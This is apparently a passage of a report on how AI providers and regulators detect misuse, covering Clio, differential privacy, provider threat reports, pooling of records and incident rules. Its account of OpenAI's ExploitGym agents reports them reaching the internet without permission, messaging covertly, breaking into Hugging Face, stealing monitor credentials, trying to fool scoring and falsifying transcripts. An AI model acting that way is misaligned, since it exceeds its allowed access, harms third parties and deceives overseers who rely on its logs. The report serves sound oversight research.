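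Clio's privacy safeguards also limit what it can detect. A network of spam accounts can form a cluster large enough to notice, and Anthropic has used Clio to find and ban one. One person asking for help with a poison may belong to no cluster, or may be hidden in a much larger one about chemistry homework. Clio therefore complements filters, which can catch a single dangerous message but may overlook many messages that look harmless individually. Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to look for harmful conversations that Anthropic's filters had missed and harmless ones that the filters had wrongly flagged.

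Their published results also exclude business customers, including everyone who uses Claude through another company's software, so they would not include the recruiter's request from the first section.

### Later systems and their privacy

Several AI companies now have similar systems, but Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) chose Clio for the privacy test in *CLIOPATRA* because the other systems they considered were too poorly documented to examine. By then Anthropic had renamed Clio to Anthropic Insights. In August 2026 the company announced a pilot programme that let outside researchers use it to study conversations with Claude, and published some of the resulting summaries.

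Anthropic also commissioned an outside privacy audit, which failed to identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues think the auditors assumed too weak an attacker. Using a local copy of Clio and invented patients, they defeated its safeguards and recovered medical information from up to 65% of the conversations they targeted. The model meant to check for leaks missed serious ones. They did not attack Anthropic's live system, and the company questioned how feasible the attack would be in practice, but it accepted the general risk and said it was exploring better filtering and tighter access. The disagreement matters more if access widens, because more people will see the summaries and could have a reason to extract private information from them.

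*Urania* (2025) tries to replace safeguards of this kind with a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy. In its basic form, the guarantee compares two collections of conversations, D and D′, that are identical except for one conversation. A system A is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S]

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. If ε is 0.1, including one conversation can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely. Someone reading the results can therefore learn very little about that conversation, whatever method they use.

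Differential privacy also keeps the operator from learning much about any single conversation. If the system would raise an alarm 1% of the time without a particular dangerous conversation in the data, then with ε at 0.1 it can raise that alarm at most about 1.1% of the time with the conversation included. A provider can therefore use differential privacy to publish trends, such as a rise in requests about a new drug, but it needs another system to find the one user planning a poisoning.

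### What it means for a mechanism to be "in production"

Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, rated twenty ways of overseeing inference. Six monitor use, seven help verify what a provider reports, and seven restrict what a model or user can do. Ansari relied mainly on Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon's own documentation, along with academic research, and gave fifteen of the twenty the highest of four ratings for readiness.

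That rating means only that at least one major provider uses the underlying technology commercially. Companies built most of this technology to bill customers, keep services running or enforce their own rules, and it would usually not be enough for a regulator.

| Mechanism | What providers already have | What a regulator would also need |
|---|---|---|
| Usage counts | The amount of text each request processes, for billing | A way to confirm that the provider's counts are honest |
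| Account tracing | Logs linking requests to a customer's account | Stronger checks on who is behind the account |
| Location records | The region that received and routed a request | Proof of where the machines that ran it are |
| Evaluation reports | Results that providers report from tests of a model | Results that outsiders can verify |
| Reasoning traces | A full or summarised account of the model's reasoning | Evidence that the account reflects what the model actually did |
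| Output filters | Software that blocks some harmful answers | Filters that still work after somebody has modified the model |

Some ratings also depend on little evidence of adoption. Ansari rates isolated environments for running AI agents as ready, although only OpenAI offered one as a finished product and the other providers told customers how to build their own.

A second person independently rated seven of the twenty mechanisms and agreed exactly with Ansari on five. Cohen's kappa measures this kind of agreement after allowing for chance:

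κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Ansari reports 0.74 using a version that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, and 0.53 using the version above. Ansari acknowledges that neither figure is very informative with only seven mechanisms. Even perfect agreement would show only that two people read the evidence the same way, not that the mechanisms work.

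Whether a mechanism works also depends on who is trying to defeat it. Ansari rated each one against users, deployers (organisations that run a model for others), developers, and people who modify a model, at three levels of resources. Thirteen of the twenty mechanisms were adequate against a user with few resources, but only three were adequate against a user with a state's resources.

The results for deployers are worse. Against a deployer with a state's resources, none of the twenty mechanisms was adequate, three gave partial protection, and seventeen were inadequate. This is almost true by definition, since such a deployer can run the model on its own machines, away from the provider whose logs and filters the mechanisms depend on. But the problem extends to deployers with fewer resources. Across all three levels of resources, Ansari found adequate protection in only eleven of the 60 ratings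 against deployers, and nine of those were against the weakest deployers. These ratings are judgements, not measurements, but they show how much central oversight depends on the cooperation of whoever runs the model.

### Hosted use that the host cannot read

Even an honest provider may be unable to see what its own machines are doing. Confidential computing has this effect by design. A chip keeps a customer's program and data in a protected area, encrypted or otherwise shielded from the rest of the machine, and issues a signed statement identifying the program loaded there. The customer's software checks the signature and sends its data only if the program is the expected one. The data stays encrypted until it is inside the protected area, and the answer is encrypted before it leaves, so the machine's owner cannot read either.

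According to Ansari, none of the four providers offered this through its ordinary service for leading models in May 2026. But people who rent machines can use it. Google's cloud has confidential machines, and recent Nvidia chips support the technique. A company could run an open-weight model on such hardware in one of the world's largest data centres and serve thousands of users without outsiders being able to read their requests.

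The compute provider still has billing and traffic records and can close the account, but it cannot use the content to decide whether to do so. A power probe like Gargiulo and Kulp's could in principle still distinguish training from inference, because it measures current outside the protected area.

Phone makers can use the same approach for requests that are too demanding for the phone, as Apple does with its Private Cloud Compute service. The phone checks which software a server is running before sending it an encrypted request, and the server deletes the request after answering. The company can count requests and see how busy its servers are, but it cannot search through what people asked. Counting these requests as centralised because they run in a data centre would therefore overestimate how much AI use anyone can oversee.

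A no-logging contract, also called a zero-retention agreement, has a similar effect on ordinary machines, but the provider can still apply a live filter, which is impossible from outside a confidential machine. According to Ansari, OpenAI kept its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and approved customers could have their content left out of the logs or choose zero retention. Google kept similar logs for 90 days, or 60 days for certain powerful models.

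These retention periods matter because investigators often learn what to look for only after the misuse has happened. If a new kind of fraud were discovered on 30 June, a provider with 30 days of logs could search back to the start of the month and identify other customers who had done the same thing. For a customer with zero retention, it could only update its filter and wait for the next attempt. It would have no records of that customer's use to analyse with systems like Clio, or to share with investigators who want to combine records from several companies.

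The provider does keep billing records, including the account and the amount of text processed. Even if the recruiter's software company had a zero-retention contract, the model provider could use these records to estimate how many CVs its model had summarised last month.

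## What providers' own records have revealed

Technical tests show what an operator could detect under known conditions. Most evidence of what operators detect in practice comes from the threat reports that AI companies publish about accounts they have closed for misuse. The companies usually describe how they responded, but seldom say how long the misuse had been going on.

### Accounts that providers caught

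Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes how hackers used Google's Gemini in the last quarter of 2025. Groups working for the governments of China, Iran, North Korea and Russia used it to research targets, write code and draft phishing messages. Google usually disabled the accounts and other assets involved. It also used what it learnt to improve its filters and train Gemini to refuse similar requests.

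In one case, Google identified more than 100,000 prompts designed to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, which Google normally shows only in summary. A competitor could use the full version to train a copy of the model. Google says its systems recognised the attack in real time and protected the reasoning. The conditions suited a central monitor because so many prompts all went to one company. Google was also the intended victim, so it had a strong reason to look for such attacks.

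Google was less successful at protecting other people. A group it calls UNC6418 used Gemini to look for email addresses and account credentials. Shortly afterwards, Google saw the group send phishing messages to all of those accounts, in a campaign aimed at Ukraine and the defence sector. Google doesn't say when it disabled the group's assets, but it didn't do so in time to prevent the phishing. Google could connect the searches to the phishing because it tracks hacking campaigns as well as running Gemini. A provider with access only to the chats would have seen searches for email addresses, which salespeople and journalists also make.

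Many of the requests were ambiguous in this way. A North Korean group that poses as corporate recruiters asked about job roles and salaries at defence and cybersecurity companies, as a real recruiter might. A Chinese group told Gemini it was a security researcher trying out a new tool. Google acknowledges that such requests make it hard to distinguish ordinary professional research from preparation for an attack. It says the hackers' coding requests triggered Gemini's safety responses. Its broader action against these groups, it says, relied on their "operational security failures", meaning mistakes in hiding who they were or what they were doing. More careful groups may therefore be missing from the report.

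Sometimes a prompt contains no evidence of misuse. In September 2025 Google found samples of malware called HONESTCUE, which sends Gemini a fixed request for code and uses the reply to download and run more malware. Google Threat Intelligence Group says that people would be unlikely to consider the prompt malicious without knowing where it came from. A filter that read every message to Gemini would probably have let it through. The group's analysts recognised the misuse by examining the malware.

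Anthropic's best-known case also involved a state-sponsored group. In November 2025 the company reported that it had detected a spying campaign in mid-September, which it attributed to China and labelled GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations and broke into a small number of them. The group told Claude that it worked for a security company, and divided the attacks into tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign, closing accounts as it found them and notifying victims and the authorities. But the discovery came too late to prevent every break-in, and outsiders cannot verify much of the account because Anthropic holds the records.

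Discussions on criminal forums provide some independent evidence that closing accounts has an effect. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) quotes forum users telling people who wanted to get round Claude's restrictions that the easy methods no longer worked. They said new methods were expensive to develop because Anthropic eventually closed the accounts. Some criminals were trying models on their own machines to avoid such bans, though most still found commercial models more useful. Even services that advertise independence may depend on a large provider. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that Xanthorox, which claimed to offer criminals its own AI model, relied on commercial ones, so their providers had a chance to notice its customers' requests.

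### VoidLink and the developer's mistake

In January 2026 Check Point Research, part of a security company, exposed VoidLink, a set of hacking tools for breaking into Linux servers and controlling them. It included more than 30 add-ons for use once inside. The design was so professional that the researchers at first attributed the tools to a team working for months.

The developer then made a security mistake that exposed the project's internal files. These showed that one person had written VoidLink with TRAE SOLO, the paid version of an AI programming tool from the Chinese company ByteDance. The developer had written detailed specifications, which an AI agent turned into a 30-week plan for three imaginary teams. The agent then did the work in under a week, producing more than 88,000 lines of code. A first working version existed by about 4 December 2025, at least four weeks before Check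 Point Research exposed the project. Check Point Research learnt of the AI's role only because of the developer's mistake.

The finished malware did not reveal how its developer made it, but the requests had gone through a commercial service, so someone other than the developer could see them. Check Point Research does not say whether ByteDance noticed anything, and an outsider cannot tell whether it missed the project or found it and kept quiet. The amount of code would not have stood out, because legitimate programmers also use such tools heavily. Requests for software that hides inside an operating system should have been easier to recognise, though security companies also write such programs for testing.

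VoidLink shows that a customer could build advanced malware on a hosted service without anyone publicly raising an alarm. It is weaker evidence against central monitoring than it first appears, because we don't know whether the monitoring failed or there was hardly any.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In the case with the fullest public records, the provider was also the user. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running the agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can exploit software flaws. It kept their records and had the power to stop them, but it needed Hugging Face's help to realise what they had done and did not do so until 20 July.

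Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. Its security software uses AI models to sort through signals from its machines, and several of these signals together revealed the agents' activity. The agents had first obtained secrets from its live systems early on Saturday 11 July. According to a chronology by the blogger Dubach, Hugging Face cut off their access on Monday 13 July, so they were inside for more than two days. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend delayed its response.

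Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) followed on 16 July. The company had worked out that an AI system was behind the attack, but did not know which model the system used or whether that model ran on a provider's servers. It could see what the attackers did on its own machines, but the records showing who had launched the attack were at OpenAI.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | Who noticed, and what followed |
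|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet from OpenAI's research systems without permission | Around this time, an OpenAI team saw unauthorised internet use and agents exchanging messages |
| 27 June | Scanned OpenAI's internal network | A monitoring tool raised an alert; staff traced it to the test and let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded an internal software store | OpenAI found that agents had taken administrator access, took the store offline and fixed it; tests resumed on 7 July |
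| 8 July | Reached the internet again | OpenAI reports no alert |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the attack and cut off access |
| 19 July | Attacked OpenAI's own systems | A monitoring tool raised an alert; staff began stopping the tests that day |
| 20 July | None relevant to the discovery | OpenAI and Hugging Face compared findings and linked the two investigations |

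The dates of events inside OpenAI come from the technical report it published on 26 August. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, had already built a similar chronology from a talk the company gave at a security conference. Willison lists OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face under 16 July, while OpenAI puts it on 17 July. OpenAI was asking, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its own data.

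The alert on 19 July concerned agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, which the company says was not part of the chain of events that led to the Hugging Face breach. While investigating the alert, staff found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored with another company. When they contacted Hugging Face on 20 July to have the credentials cancelled, they learnt that it had already cancelled two because an attacker had stolen them. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the name of one of OpenAI's servers and the outside account where the agents had stored the files.

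In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said its security team had discovered the "anomalous activity internally". This is true of the attack on OpenAI's own systems, but the team did not link its agents to the breach at Hugging Face until nine days after that breach began. By then, Hugging Face had stopped the attack and disclosed it publicly. If the agents had not also attacked OpenAI's infrastructure, the company might have taken even longer to make the link.

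### Warnings that people saw

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs before the breach and failed to act on them. The company accepts that some of them could have led to an earlier response.

The clearest example is the alert of 27 June, which came within a day of the agents gaining administrator access to the software store. Staff correctly traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the store as a message board, but they advised that there was no need to stop the test. Two weeks later, agents from another run of the same test broke into Hugging Face. The company could see the activity on 27 June but did not use its ability to act on it.

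A plausible reason for this mistake is that staff expect agents in a hacking test to do things that look like hacking, so an alert that would alarm a bank's staff may seem routine. The false-alarm problem affects the people who read the filters' output as well as the filters themselves.

OpenAI responded more strongly on 5 July, and the charge of inaction fits that response less well. It took the software store offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and reported the flaw to the software's maker. But the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or grasp why it mattered, although staff had found it eight days earlier. OpenAI fixed the flaw it knew about and restarted the tests. Within a day or so, the agents were back on the internet and had a new way to exchange messages. In a large company, some employees can have read a record while the person who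 needs it does not know it exists.

On 19 July the alert came at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime the agents gained control of more of OpenAI's systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for sensors belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool, which was supposed to watch the agents. OpenAI does not report that the agents used these credentials to interfere with the monitoring, but a single monitor can become a single point of failure if the agents it watches obtain its credentials.

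The incident is weaker evidence of how well OpenAI monitors its customers. The company had switched off its product filters so that it could measure everything the models could do. Its programme for monitoring models' reasoning had focused more on employees who used AI to write code and less on research tests. In later experiments, an automatic reviewer that OpenAI offers to customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each of the recordings it checked. However, OpenAI chose those recordings after it knew what had happened, and an unfamiliar attack may be harder to recognise.

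### Rebuilding the attack from records

Investigators learnt far more about the attack on Hugging Face afterwards than anybody had known during it. The company used AI agents to analyse over 17,000 recorded events and reconstructed the sequence in hours rather than the days it would normally have needed. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes at length from a fuller reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July.

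Hugging Face needed records from outside its own platform to reconstruct the attack. The agents had used a machine outside both companies as a base, and Hugging Face recovered some of their logs from it while fighting off the attack. It then matched these logs with those from its own platform. If the agents had deleted the files on that machine, the reconstruction would have had large gaps.

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial hosted models, but the providers' filters blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands. It then ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company. Hugging Face says it isn't arguing against such filters, but it advises other companies to have a capable local model ready before an attack.

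OpenAI invited outsiders to examine its records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report on their six days at the company's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that studies the abilities and risks of AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They examined more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted to the message board, and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 of these had joined the attack.

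Hugging Face had inferred from the agents' actions that the attack was meant to steal the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues could also read the agents' reasoning in the transcripts, and concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's report, published the same day, still describes an attempt to find or steal solutions. Investigators can disagree about an attack's purpose even with very detailed records, but metadata alone would have given them little evidence of it.

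The records also had flaws. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified small parts of the record, for example by making it look as though they had run a different command. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its monitors finally see. These statements could both be true if OpenAI keeps a separate, protected copy, but Wijk and colleagues did not see the company's report before publication and did not check its claims. Whether the system being watched can edit a provider's logs matters a great deal to anyone who relies on them.

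The amount of material was another obstacle. Wijk and colleagues had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, and they used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free. OpenAI did not manage to gather all the relevant transcripts at first, and it invited the team back twice to answer questions and provide a fuller set. The team did not discover until their last visit that a word they had taken for a stage of a project was an agent's name. Even then, the data left out a small fraction of the activity.

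OpenAI also decided which dates Wijk and colleagues could study and could remove any non-public information from what they published. It allowed them to quote thirty passages of the agents' raw reasoning. They stand by their conclusions, but say they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, and that this worry influenced some decisions about wording and redactions. Outside investigators who depend on an invitation have less freedom than inspectors with a legal right of access.

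### Reconstruction and intervention

Investigators can reconstruct an attack from records only if the records survive until somebody knows to look for them, whereas monitoring can help stop an attack only if somebody recognises the danger and acts before the damage is done.

How long a provider keeps its logs matters mainly for reconstructing past events. According to OpenAI, its agents first wrote a file to the software store on 20 April and left their first message there on 12 May. If the company had kept only 30 days of these logs, as it does by default when monitoring customers for abuse, an investigation that began on 20 July could have gone back only to 20 June, which would have covered the attack on Hugging Face but not how the agents came to exchange messages. Ninety days of logs would have reached back to 21 April, early enough to include the first message but not the first file.

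Keeping logs for longer would not have stopped the attack, however. The time to intervene was between the alert of 27 June and the first theft of Hugging Face's secrets on 11 July. OpenAI estimates that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but it designed that system after studying this attack. Staff also might not have acted on such an alert, since in June they had let the test continue.

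OpenAI's new rules try to close this gap. The system should notify staff within 30 minutes of finding worrying activity, with the most serious alerts going to on-duty staff at any hour. Staff should pause the activity if they cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also working on software that would end a test automatically if nobody responded to an alert. In June, by contrast, the test continued because staff saw no need to stop it. The new approach will interrupt more harmless work, which a company may tolerate in its own research but would find harder to impose on millions of paying customers.

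Reconstruction still has value when it comes too late for the first victim. Anthropic's ten-day investigation allowed it to notify organisations attacked by GTG-1002. Google used its findings to improve its filters, which may make it harder for the next group to try the same thing. OpenAI identified accounts that its agents had used on other companies' services and contacted those companies. But these benefits go to later or less seriously affected victims. A provider's ability to explain an attack afterwards would be of little help to a government that wanted to prevent a single catastrophic one.

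### The cases nobody published

All these reports share a selection bias, because providers choose which cases to publish and cannot publish the ones they never noticed. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks of abusive accounts since February 2024. That figure is consistent with a total of about 80 networks if the company caught and reported half of them, or about 4,000 if it caught and reported one in a hundred. A rise in the figure could mean that abuse was spreading or that detection was improving.

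The published cases probably also differ from those that went undetected or unpublished. Google has tracked many government hacking groups elsewhere for years, so it is more likely to recognise them in Gemini's records than to spot an unknown person acting alone. Check Point Research warns that the most capable criminals leave far fewer traces on public forums than beginners do. Google and Check Point both sell security services, which gives them a commercial reason to publicise striking cases. An AI company may prefer to publish cases in which its monitoring worked.

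METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder. Without systematic tracking, nobody can say what share of all such incidents these represent. METR wants companies to do that tracking and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst incidents.

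The Hugging Face attack in July became public because the victim detected it and published first. A smaller, earlier incident became public only after that attack led OpenAI to search its own records. On 26 May, OpenAI's agents found six exposed access tokens belonging to Hugging Face users and used them to create a repository and run a small program on Hugging Face's service. OpenAI described the incident in its August report, three months after it happened, and says it has no evidence of a connection with the July attack.

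## Combining records across organisations

A provider can search only its own records. Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face could fully explain the July 2026 break-in until they compared findings. The same limit helps anyone who divides misuse among several providers so that each sees too little to become suspicious.

Some companies appear to do this already. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The companies allegedly wanted to train their own models on Claude's answers, a practice called distillation. The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, but Anthropic could link them because they all used its service. The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI describe a harder case in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale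 Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They say Chinese companies spread their requests over several American providers to avoid detection at any one of them, and switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks them.

### How weak signals add up

Suppose nine providers each count one kind of suspicious event, such as a new account asking how to make a certain poison, and each normally sees an average of 9 a week. If the events occur at random and independently, the weekly count has a standard deviation of 3, meaning it typically differs from the average by about 3. Each provider sets its alarm at 18 events, which is three standard deviations above average.

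One week, a group makes 6 extra requests to every provider. Each provider counts 15 requests, which is only two standard deviations above average, so no alarm goes off.

If the providers add their counts, they expect 81 events in a normal week. The standard deviation of the total is only 9, not 27, because a high count at one provider often offsets a low count at another. The 54 extra requests therefore put the total six standard deviations above average, which would almost never happen by chance. In general, if n providers each see d extra events and each count has a standard deviation of s, the pooled signal is

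(n × d) / (√n × s) = √n × (d / s)

so nine providers together see a signal three times as strong as any one of them.

If the providers instead lowered their own alarm thresholds to 15, each would raise a false alarm in about 4% of ordinary weeks, or about 19 a year across all nine.

The calculation assumes that the providers' counts rise and fall independently, but a news story about a poisoning could lead people to ask all nine about the same poison. If the correlation between any two providers' counts is ρ, the pooled standard deviation becomes 9 × √(1 + 8ρ). At a correlation of 0.375, the standard deviation doubles to 18, and the same 54 requests only just reach the alarm threshold.

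The providers must also count the same thing. Suppose eight count accounts but the ninth counts messages, and each suspicious account sends 100 messages. The ninth provider's count would average 900 with a standard deviation of 300, so its variation would dominate the total. The total would be about 2.2 standard deviations above average, hardly better than one provider alone.

Someone must also decide in advance which events to add together. The group might ask one provider about chemistry, another about delivery addresses and a third about security cameras. The providers would file these requests under different headings, so no single total would rise by 54. Analysts could try many combinations, but if they checked 1,000 unrelated totals every week, one or two would rise more than three standard deviations above average by chance. They would also have to remove duplicates, since a request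 made through another company's software can appear in both that company's log and the model provider's.

Pooling records can hide misuse that a single provider would have caught. Twelve extra requests to one provider put its count four standard deviations above its average, but put the pooled count only 1.3 standard deviations above the pooled average. Providers therefore also need to keep their own alarms.

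### Four designs

The simplest way to combine records is a central database. Each provider sends copies to one organisation, which converts them into a common format, removes duplicates and links accounts that share details such as a payment card. Analysts who can search all the records could detect the extra requests in the example, identify the accounts behind them and later ask questions that nobody had anticipated. Of the four designs, only this one gives them much chance of noticing a group that asks each provider about something different.

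Companies can also exchange warning indicators, as they often do in cybersecurity. A provider that catches an abuser sends the others a few identifying details, such as an internet address or the wording of a prompt that defeats filters. The others search their own logs and decide what to do. This is quick, but it starts only after one provider has caught an abuser, and in the example no provider's monitoring flags anything.

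In a federated query, the records stay where they are. A coordinator sends all nine providers a question, such as how many new accounts asked about the poison last week. Each provider runs the query on its own records, checks the result and returns only the number. The coordinator adds nine counts of 15, gets 135 and raises the alarm. The US Food and Drug Administration's Sentinel system studies the safety of medicines in much the same way. Insurers and health systems keep their patients' records and run the agency's analyses themselves.

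Federated queries can still expose individuals. If one query counts the people in a village who asked about a drug, and the next counts the same people except those at one address, the difference shows how many people at that address asked about it. Providers therefore have to review the queries as well as the results.

Encrypted joint computation hides even the individual counts. In one simple method, each provider splits its count into three random-looking numbers that add up to the count when the thousands are ignored. A provider with 15 events might choose 412, 377 and 226, which add up to 1,015. It sends each number to a different organisation. Each organisation adds the numbers it receives from all nine providers and publishes its total. The three totals add up to 135, the providers' combined count, again ignoring the thousands. Two of the organisations could not work out a provider's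 count even if they cooperated, because the missing number could be anything from 0 to 999. Researchers at Boston University have used a similar method to measure the pay gap between men and women across local employers without seeing any employer's payroll.

Adding numbers this way takes little computing. Matching accounts or comparing texts is much slower and needs specialist programming. Mistakes are also hard to trace. If a provider enters 150 instead of 15, the total sets off an alarm, but nobody can see whose count was wrong.

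| Design | What could leak | Main cost | Single point of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central database | Every provider's records | Secure storage and a common format | Yes, for both service and secrecy; a backup prevents an outage but gives thieves another target |
| Warning indicators | Names of suspects, and hints about how providers detect them | Staff to check warnings | Not if companies can also send warnings directly; one false warning can spread to all of them |
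| Federated queries | Each provider's counts, and individuals if the questions are too narrow | Common definitions, and staff at every provider | The coordinator, for the service but not for the records |
| Encrypted joint computation | Only the total, unless the organisations collude | Specialist programming and slow complex searches | For the service, any of the three organisations; for secrecy, none |

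The last design can tolerate the loss of one organisation if the providers split their counts so that any two of the three can recover the total. Two dishonest organisations could then also recover each provider's count.

A provider under a no-logging contract has no conversations to pool or search. But its live filter can still count suspicious conversations before the provider discards them, and that count is enough for a federated query or a joint computation if someone chose in advance which category to count.

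In any of these designs, if all nine providers used the same filter, anyone who learned to fool it would disappear from all nine counts.

### What AI companies share

An industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, runs the main information exchange between AI companies. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 and are testing it among themselves. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists what they may share: weaknesses in models, such as prompts that defeat their safeguards; threats, such as suspected attackers; and dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security, such as improving their filters or planning incident responses.

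The companies are mostly exchanging warnings and research findings. They are not combining usage records, so the exchange would probably miss the group in the example. The agreement also defines threats as attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them. A fraudster who opens an ordinary account and asks for persuasive emails may fall outside that definition.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, reports that members have shared information about security flaws and collections of prompts that defeat safeguards, and that this has supported their efforts to make their models safer. It gives no figures for how many warnings members sent, how quickly others acted on them or how much misuse they stopped. The Forum plans to invite other leading AI companies to take part. Until those companies join, someone blocked by all six members can try a competitor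 such as xAI.

Distillation gives the companies an unusually strong reason to cooperate. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use the Forum to share signs of it, according to a Bloomberg report carried in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. OpenAI confirmed that it takes part, and the other two declined to comment. US officials estimate that unauthorised distillation costs American AI companies billions of dollars a year in profit. The companies would gain much less from warning each other about a customer who defrauds strangers. Their cooperation on distillation is therefore weak evidence that they would share information about other misuse as readily.

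The US government has created something closer to a central database, but for software flaws. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* describes Gold Eagle, a voluntary clearinghouse that collects flaws found by AI, checks them, removes duplicates and helps get them fixed. Gold Eagle avoids the two hardest problems of pooling usage records. Contributors can agree on what they are counting, because a flaw is the same whoever finds it, and they don't have to hand over anyone's conversations.

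Public databases such as the AI Incident Database collect reports of harm from AI, largely from the news. Bollinger and colleagues rate them as easy to use but only moderately valuable for detecting AI systems that escape human control. They recommend a federated international monitoring body that is independent of AI developers and funded from outside the industry. They also want cloud companies and other infrastructure providers to share data with independent monitors, because most organisations that can see the relevant traffic are not looking for escaped AI systems.

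### What regulators can demand

Laws on AI incidents usually require a report after a single serious event. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an authority within 24 hours. The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report, without undue delay, serious incidents such as deaths or major disruption to essential services.

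These duties would not reveal the group in the example, because 15 questions about a poison are not an incident at any of the nine providers. The Frontier Model Forum argues that voluntary sharing suits such early signs better, because a duty to report every oddity would overwhelm officials with trivial reports. It also warns that companies will share less with each other if doing so exposes them to reporting duties. The Forum has an interest in this argument because its members would benefit from narrow duties, but the false-alarm arithmetic supports its point about trivial reports.

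The European Commission has had a stronger tool since 2 August 2026, when its enforcement powers over general-purpose models began. It can require their makers to supply documents and information, evaluate the models itself, and fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In principle it could put the same question to every provider and add up the answers, which would be a federated query backed by law. But the Commission must state the purpose of each request, and the request must concern compliance with the Act. The power does not give officials the continuous view of what people use AI for that a weekly alarm would need.

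Governments are also seeking voluntary commitments. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that several governments and seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, backed better incident reporting in a joint appeal announced in Paris on 9 November. The French presidency's statement set no timetable or penalties.

Common definitions may come from the companies themselves. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI that would write guidelines for reporting safety incidents and set qualifications for auditors, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* first reported that they hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. It is reportedly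 modelled on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). But US law requires most brokers to join FINRA, and a government agency supervises it. A body without either feature could agree on which incidents companies should record, but could not force them to do so.

### Evaluators inside the companies

A pooled total depends on each company counting honestly, so someone has to check how each one produces its count. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with roughly the same access as an employee.

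Anthropic has gone further so far. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had started to receive this access and would publish its results. The team's six researchers have company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report. Anthropic gave up the right to block what METR publishes. It can ask METR to remove customer data, legally privileged information and details of how its models are built, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. These terms give METR more freedom to publish than Wijk and colleagues had at OpenAI in August, when the company could remove any non-public information.

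Other evaluators at Anthropic have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, needs Anthropic's permission to publish. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture, a consulting firm, already had a joint business with Anthropic, and that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's evaluation work. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

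On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

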